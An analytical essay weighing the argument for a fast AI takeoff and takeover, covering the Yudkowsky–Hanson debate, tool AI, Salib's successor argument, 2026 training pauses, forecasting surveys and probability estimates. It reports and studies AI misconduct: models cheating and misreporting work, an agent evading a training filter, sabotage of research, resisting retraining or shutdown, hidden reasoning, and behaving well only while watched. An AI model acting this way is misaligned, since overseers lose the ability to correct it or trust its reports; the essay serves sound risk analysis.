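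He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists may revise. It also needs a precise definition of "safe", which nobody has. The closest he came to a provably safe design needed far too much computing power to build. Yudkowsky wanted guarantees because he expected an AI to change itself about a billion times. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, at least one almost certainly would. For a 99% chance of getting through a billion changes, the risk per change would have to be about one in 100 billion, and no testing programme could confirm a risk that small. With ten generations of successors and a 1% risk in each, the chance of getting through is about 90%. The present loop has far fewer steps, so the risk per step doesn't have to be as small, though each step is a much bigger change.

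Goertzel proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot servants, and studying their ethics as well as their abilities, rather than relying on theory alone. People would then decide together what to do next, and might decide to pause. He thought delay would also harm people, because advanced AI could cure diseases.

The main reply is that good behaviour in a weak system may not last. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, quoted Bostrom's version of it in 2011: "When dumb, smarter is safer", but "when smart, smarter is more dangerous." A slightly clever machine has fewer accidents as it improves, but a very clever one with the wrong goal might behave well while its makers could still switch it off. They could therefore learn little from its record about how it would behave later.

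Goertzel was largely right about the path of AI development. Progress has been gradual enough for developers to learn a lot from early systems, including that models sometimes cheat on tasks and misreport their work. Theorists working without such systems could not have measured how often that happens. But developers cannot directly observe in any early system how an AI behaves once it no longer needs its makers' approval, which is the case the fifth premise is about.

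The two sides were closer in practice than their dispute suggests. Goertzel and Pitt thought Friendliness could not be guaranteed and looked for ways to make it more likely. One of their nine proposals was to keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with plenty of human involvement, which is much the same as a controlled ascent. Another was to develop advanced AI sooner, before technology became so plentiful that people who cared little about ethics could build it by brute force.

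### Tools that report and do not act

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether a powerful AI had to act at all. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) discusses an AI that would work like Google Maps, which finds a route but does not drive the car. The user states a goal, and the program predicts what each possible action would lead to, scores the results against the goal, displays the best plan and stops. Only the part that makes predictions has to be superhuman, and it could be a good prediction method that people had understood and put on fast hardware. Such a program might appear overnight without rewriting its own code. In 2012 Karnofsky argued publicly for this distinction between tools and agents.

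Tallinn objected that a program given an extremely hard question might do harm while answering it, for instance by taking over more computers. Karnofsky saw nothing in his own outline that would make the program do so, since it only ran fixed data through a fixed method. Tallinn's better point was that such a tool would not stay a tool, because anyone could attach a short "master" program that repeatedly asked it for the best next action and carried that action out. Rival groups would also be under pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people.

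Karnofsky accepted that the tool would be dangerous, but thought the danger would come mainly from its users. Whoever had it first could ask it for superweapons, and a week's lead might be enough. He thought research on Friendliness would do little to prevent this, because a greedy owner would ignore it and a responsible one would not need it.

Tallinn's prediction about master programs fits what companies later did fairly well. A language model by itself produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop that carries out the actions it outputs and feeds back the results. The commercial pressure is also clear at Anthropic, whose agents spent most of their session time waiting for people. Tools that don't act are feasible, and a careful developer could still prefer them for the riskiest work, but they protect the world only if everyone with a comparable system does the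 same.

Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was also on the 2011 call. He thought the most likely outcome was that concepts such as "Friendly" and "unFriendly" would not apply at all to what happened.

### Why an AI might not want a successor

Salib, a law professor, turned the argument for premise 5 against premise 2. If it is hard to give a more capable system the right goals, then an AI faces the same difficulty as people do when it considers building a better AI. (He speaks of what an AI wants or fears only as a description of how it would behave.)

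Suppose an AI makes a more capable successor and gives it a copy of its own goal. If the goal is "maximise the paper clips that I make", the successor will want to make the paper clips itself, so the two will compete for metal. The AI might instead train the successor on the same reward, but the successor could still learn a different goal. An AI that values bending wire might produce one that values casting metal, which makes more paper clips but no bent wire. Identical copies avoid the risks of new training, though copies with selfish goals would still be rivals. Faster hardware is the safest route, but it might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

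Whether an AI hesitates to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger, improving AI, and giving a successor the right goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order. Seeing the danger takes only a basic understanding of goals, while improving AI takes expert knowledge. Giving a successor the right goals comes last because there are far more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goals. He therefore predicted that AI would plateau at roughly human level, "at least if the AIs have any say". On a Lawfare podcast he said that if AI grasps the risk first, the danger from self-improvement should be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story.

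The argument works best for an AI with settled goals of its own and the freedom to refuse, and today's systems may have neither. A company that trains a model to improve AI rewards it for producing a better model, so the model may have learned to aim for a stronger successor. Salib excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI and that are not aware of their own goals. A wide range of systems fall between those tools and his independent agent, and they do research because people tell them to. Claude took on much more of Anthropic's research during 2026, so any reluctance did not stop it from helping. An AI that expects its makers to replace it soon anyway might also prefer to influence its replacement.

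An AI that would refuse to create a very different successor might still accept a minor edit to itself, and then another, without ever noticing a point at which to stop. If each edit changed 1% of its remaining original priorities, about 37% of them would be left after a hundred edits. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib observes that a system whose values had already drifted would not want to go back, because it would now be protecting its new values. This is close to Yudkowsky's default case, in which an AI's values drift during careless self-improvement and then freeze. A cautious AI could foresee the drift and refuse the first edit, but it would have to understand its own parameters to know which edits were safe, and people cannot yet interpret those parameters for it.

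Even where the argument succeeds, it is only partly good news. An AI that refused to improve itself for fear of creating a successor with different goals would have the same reason to resist retraining meant to correct its goals. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human research by corrupting data and planting bugs. He presents this as a way they could save people from superintelligence, but the same sabotage could prevent people from repairing the AIs. If he is right, a runaway takeoff is less likely, but premise 5 is more plausible for the same kind of AI.

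### Correction in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems working as automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. Alignment failures are cases in which a model's goals or conduct depart from what its makers intended. If such work can keep pace with AI's growing abilities, makers would not have to finish it before self-improvement begins. But a mitigation may only make a failure rarer, and researchers can target only the failures they know about, so they would miss a goal that a model was hiding. If alignment work succeeded, an AI could also reliably pass on its goals, and it would no longer have the reason Salib gives for hesitating to build a successor.

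Developers also showed that they could halt training and hold back a release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepared its latest models for release. The company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round a filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In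 internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These cases count against the claim that nobody could act in time. The companies noticed faults and stopped, giving up time and probably revenue, and no model prevented them. In effect they carried out a controlled ascent, though they were mostly responding to an incident or a worrying test rather than a limit fixed in advance. But stopping a system is easier than correcting it. A pause doesn't change the model's goals, and a company that cancels a release may still use the model internally. None of these systems was anywhere near able to take over the world, so the pauses are good evidence about the period when makers are still stronger than their systems, but much weaker evidence about what comes after.

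How long that period lasts depends partly on whether people can tell what a model is trying to do. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or deception. This reasoning has been getting harder to follow. Training that rewards correct answers does not specifically encourage clear English, and a private shorthand may work just as well. In 2001, Yudkowsky advised assuming that an AI could hide unFriendly thoughts if it tried. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, developers will have to judge a model mostly by its behaviour, and a capable model with a goal they would want to remove has a strong reason to behave well while they are watching.

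## How much confidence the evidence allows

For a time, a model that behaves well only while people are watching looks just like one with good goals. Similarly, self-improvement that will accelerate out of control can look almost the same at the start as self-improvement that will slow down, so people may have to decide what to do before they know which is happening.

### Why early observations say little

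The two cases worked out earlier, the accelerating case A and the fading case B, look much alike at first. After six months, efficiency has risen 1.79-fold in case A and 1.71-fold in case B, a difference of about 5%. The increases are 3.5-fold and 2.8-fold after one year, and 18-fold and 7-fold after two.

Nobody can measure software efficiency to within 5%. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list disagree widely, partly because they measure different things, but even a single method leaves a wide margin of error. One estimate Tadepalli uses, based on 231 language models, is that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months. Its 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold. The first-year gain in either case falls well within that range.

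By a rough calculation, an observer would learn very little in the first six months. Suppose she thinks the two cases equally likely, and her measurements are typically off by about 25%. If her reading after six months matches case A exactly, her confidence in case A should rise from 50% to 50.4%. An exact match after one year would raise it to about 58%, and after two years to over 99%.

Even that is too generous, because it assumes she knows how fast progress was at the start. If a fading loop like case B began at 3.3-fold a year instead of threefold, its gain after six months would equal case A's. She would do better to compare one year's gain with the next, which takes two years but doesn't require knowing the starting rate. Efficiency rises 3.5-fold in the first year of case A and 5.2-fold in the second, whereas in case B it rises 2.8-fold and then 2.6-fold.

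Whether two years is soon enough depends on the timetable. In case A, the pace after two years is 1.8 times its starting value, and it takes about two more years to reach ten times. In the faster calculation by Chan and colleagues, the pace reaches 1.8 times its starting value after about eight months and ten times about nine months later.

The usual measure of returns, growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort, could also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it is exact only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. If a company suddenly puts many more AI researchers to work, effort jumps at once but the improvements take time to arrive. The measured return then falls, even if the true return hasn't changed. The start of a takeoff could therefore look like disappointing research progress.

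The pace of progress in the first few months after full automation would therefore be poor evidence of whether something dramatic was coming. Progress in the months before full automation would be even weaker evidence, because companies would still be adding staff and chips, and an observer would have to work out how much of the progress those explain.

### Multiplying the premises

Since direct observation settles so little, people have tried to estimate the fast-takeoff argument's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its five premises, all of which it needs. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 59%. If each has a 60% chance, that falls to 8%.

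In 2012 a critic of Yudkowsky's institute argued that the case for donating to it was bound to be weak because it depended on so many conditions. Explosive self-improvement would have to be logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible and the default result of building a general AI, and people would have to develop that AI quickly. He listed four more conditions, including that the institute could solve the problem of Friendliness and that its research wouldn't make matters worse. He didn't estimate the probability of any of the nine conditions.

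The way he divided the argument makes it look weaker than it is. Anything economically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible, so his first three conditions amount to one. Someone who gave each of them 80% and multiplied would get 51%, when the right answer is 80%. His condition about quick development isn't needed, because a takeoff could be fast even if people took a century to reach the point where it began.

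A defender in the same online debate used the method to reach the opposite result. He multiplied the probabilities of half a dozen assumptions, such as that human intelligence is mainly responsible for technology, and got more than 80%. But that figure was only for the claim that people could in principle build systems far better than themselves at developing technology, which is a much weaker claim than that an AI would take over. The result of this kind of calculation depends mostly on which assumptions are chosen.

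There is a subtler mistake in treating the premises as unrelated. Suppose there is an even chance that intelligence is a very powerful thing to have more of. If it is, each of the five premises has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 30% chance. Averaged over the two possibilities, every premise has a 60% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 8%. The true figure is 30%, because the premises tend to be true together:

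½ × 0.9<sup>5</sup> + ½ × 0.3<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.30

Multiplying the probabilities works if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. In this example, the right numbers to multiply are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. They rise because each premise that turns out true makes it more likely that intelligence is powerful. People who estimate each premise separately will tend to miss that rise.

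Shared causes don't always matter much, though. In Tadepalli's simulations, the return for efficiency was high enough in 56% of the draws and the return for capability in 85%. Both were high enough in 49%, close to the 48% you get by multiplying the two figures. The two returns share an input, the growth of research labour, but the uncertainty about efficiency was so large that this connection made little difference.

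Sotala's point that catastrophe has several routes is a good reply to doubts about the fourth premise, which requires only one route to work, but it doesn't support the other premises. If there is a 20% chance that self-improvement accelerates for long enough, the whole argument has at most a 20% chance of being right, however many ways a superintelligence would have of seizing control. Disasters that need no fast takeoff, such as a gradual handover of power to machines, add to the total danger but don't make this argument more likely to be right.

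To be 90% confident in the whole argument, a person has to be about 98% confident, on average, in each of its five premises, given the ones before it. To be 99% confident that the argument fails, she has to give each premise only about a 40% chance, given the ones before it, or find one that is nearly impossible. The evidence for the second and third premises is far too weak to justify 98% confidence, and no one has shown that any of the five is nearly impossible. Anyone who is sure that a fast takeover would happen, or sure that it would not, is claiming to know more than the evidence supports.

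### What experts expect

AI researchers might know something that the published evidence leaves out, so several people have asked them.

The critic who made the case about conjunctions also sent written questions to AI researchers in 2011 and 2012. One question was how likely a human-level AI was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, raised the possibility that even the best algorithms would get "strongly diminishing intelligence returns" from extra computing power. Interviews like these are useful for learning researchers' reasons, but they are a poor guide to how common an opinion is, because the interviewer chooses whom to ask and many people never reply.

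Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a more systematic poll in 2012 and 2013, with 170 replies from people at two AI conferences, members of a Greek AI association and highly cited researchers. They asked people to suppose that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to estimate the chance that some machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The 10% is the typical respondent's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, but people sometimes report it as the share of experts who expect one.

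AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked about the feedback loop itself in its 2023 survey, which drew replies from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals and at leading conferences. It described an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. A majority of those asked gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. This seems at odds with the 10%, but that question assumed a machine that matches typical workers, while this one assumed that AI had already taken over nearly all research, which is a much stronger starting point.

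In August 2025 METR published a smaller forecasting exercise, a pilot study about "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) gave 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic made a much stronger forecast in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously. He sees more of the relevant work than most forecasters do, but he also helped to found a company that is trying to automate it.

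These survey questions are about the speed of progress or the ability of machines, but the argument also depends on whether one system would pull away from the rest, gain control, and resist correction. An expert on training language models has no special knowledge of whether governments would notice a takeover in time. The surveys are decent evidence that informed people don't consider very fast progress absurd and that most don't consider it certain, but they can't be used to estimate the probability of a takeover.

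### How the predictions of 2008 have fared

We can also judge whom to trust by what they got right before. In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about several things that have since become clearer.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge store of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was right |
| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
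| Will AI designs converge, so that improvements spread? | Probably not before a takeoff | Yes | Mostly as Hanson expected |
| How much hardware does powerful AI need? | Perhaps one desktop computer | Progress waits for cheaper hardware | Hanson is well ahead |
| Can AI do without the knowledge people have built up? | Largely, with a good design | No | Mixed |

Yudkowsky's largest error was about computing power. He expected better algorithms to matter most, and guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. Hanson thought AI advanced when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which fairly describes what followed. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010, or at least a millionfold in a decade.

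Yudkowsky has since argued that researchers relied on huge computers only because they weren't clever enough to do without them. He could still be right about what the best possible design requires, and the human brain does run on very little power. But anyone who had planned around his view in 2008 would have been badly surprised by the next fifteen years.

The error matters to the fast-takeoff argument because it means a small hidden project is less likely to get ahead. But there is also a reason for concern, because if powerful AI needs enormous data centres, whoever first automates research will already own the machines to run a vast number of automated researchers.

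Hanson was right that designs would converge. Most leading systems now use variants of one design, and a better training method for one kind of model often helps with others. What a model has learned is harder to share than designs or methods. Engineers can combine two models by averaging their parameters, but this works best when both began from the same partly trained model, and companies still train most new models from scratch. Yudkowsky's claim about AIs that think in different languages was therefore partly right, though such differences have done little to stop methods from spreading.

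The evidence is mixed on how much AI depends on human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his position. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to improve quickly. Later language models, which are far more general, depend on an enormous quantity of human writing.

Hanson's predictions have held up somewhat better on the questions closest to the third premise, and Yudkowsky's on which technology would lead to human-level AI. But this judgment depends on which predictions one picks and how one reads them, and careful readers of the debate have reached opposite verdicts. It also covers only the approach to human-level AI. The two men disagreed mainly about what happens after that, which nothing has tested yet. Their record is a reason to doubt that an AI built by one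 programmer in a basement could outgrow the world, but only a slight reason to doubt that a large company's AI could.

### Acting without confidence

People can act sensibly on a danger they think unlikely, as householders do when they insure against fire.

Yudkowsky made a strong version of this point in 2001, arguing that a 0.1% chance of the extreme case can matter as much as the certainty of a much smaller one. This holds if the stakes in the extreme case are a thousand times higher, which seems a modest assumption when they include the whole future of humanity.

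The argument that enormous stakes justify acting on a tiny probability can justify almost anything. If there is no limit to the stakes, no probability is small enough to ignore. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to harm a trillion people. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always raise the stakes by naming a larger number. Real decisions also have tiny chances of enormous outcomes on both sides. Delaying advanced AI might prevent a takeover, or it might leave people without the tool that would have saved them from a plague. Without evidence that one is more likely than the other, the size of the stakes doesn't help us decide.

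Precaution also uses up money and talent, so a large danger that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less effort than a small one with a known remedy. In an example from the 2012 critic, unfriendly AI has a 60% chance of wiping out humanity and another danger has a 10% chance. If a donor's money is less than a sixth as likely to solve the AI problem as the other one, it does more good spent on the other.

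These objections are much weaker when the probability isn't tiny. Suppose a safety measure gives up 1% of the benefits of advanced AI and halves the chance of losing all of them. If that chance is 5%, the measure is clearly worthwhile, because it saves an expected 2.5% of the benefits and gives up 1%. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves only 0.05%, and its supporters have to argue that much more is at stake than the benefits of AI. Nobody can justify a precise figure for the probability of a fast takeover. But given the premises reviewed so far, a figure as low as 0.1% seems hard to defend, and measures that sacrifice little don't need one much higher. A ban lasting decades would give up far more, so its supporters need a correspondingly stronger case.

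Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict explosive growth, because such growth would be extraordinary. Safety engineers put it on whoever wants to build something dangerous. Both can be right, because Thorstad's rule is sensible for deciding what to believe and the engineers' rule is sensible for deciding what to permit, at least when a mistake would be permanent. A drug regulator, for example, may think a new pill is probably harmless and still refuse to approve it without a trial, even if nobody has proved it poisonous. It is a mistake to use Thorstad's rule to argue that no precautions are needed, or the engineers' rule to argue that disaster is likely.

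Some policies also can't be carried out without better measurements. Tadepalli suggests that a government could rule out a software-driven explosion by capping the growth of efficiency, which is enough on its own in his model. At his central estimate, the return for efficiency would have to fall by only about 6%. But efficiency growth is measured so poorly that a regulator could not tell whether the cap was working. The cap would also slow the progress that makes AI cheaper for its users.

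### What would change the odds

AI companies already have the most informative figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the computing used to train recent models, spending on each kind of research input, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Publishing these would be much less of a burden than a ban or a cap, and would be useful whichever side is right.

A reasonable person should worry more if gains in software efficiency accelerated for two years running at a company whose staff and chips were barely growing. Another warning would be a controlled trial in which better models raised research productivity by more than the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, which would be much stronger evidence than another staff survey. It would also be a warning if AI systems began to choose better research directions than the best human researchers.

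If the gap between a company's best internal model and what its rivals can build grew from months to the equivalent of years, today's close race would no longer be reassuring about the third premise. For the later premises, it would be alarming if a system kept itself running for weeks against a determined effort to shut it down, or if models passed every safety test and then behaved differently once they had good reason to think nobody was checking.

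Other results should reduce the worry. The strongest evidence would be a laboratory that had automated nearly all its research but still saw progress slow over two years after it stopped adding chips. Six months of slowing would not be enough, because early readings are so uninformative. It would also be reassuring if trials showed that extra AI researchers achieved little without extra computing for experiments, or if there were evidence that rivals copied new methods faster as the methods came faster, which would keep a lead from growing.

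Finally, researchers could plant a bad goal in a capable model and see whether a second team, not told what the goal was, could find and remove it. If teams kept succeeding as models became more capable, the claim that correction must come first would lose much of its support. Repeated failures with today's models would strengthen the claim, even if no takeoff was in sight.
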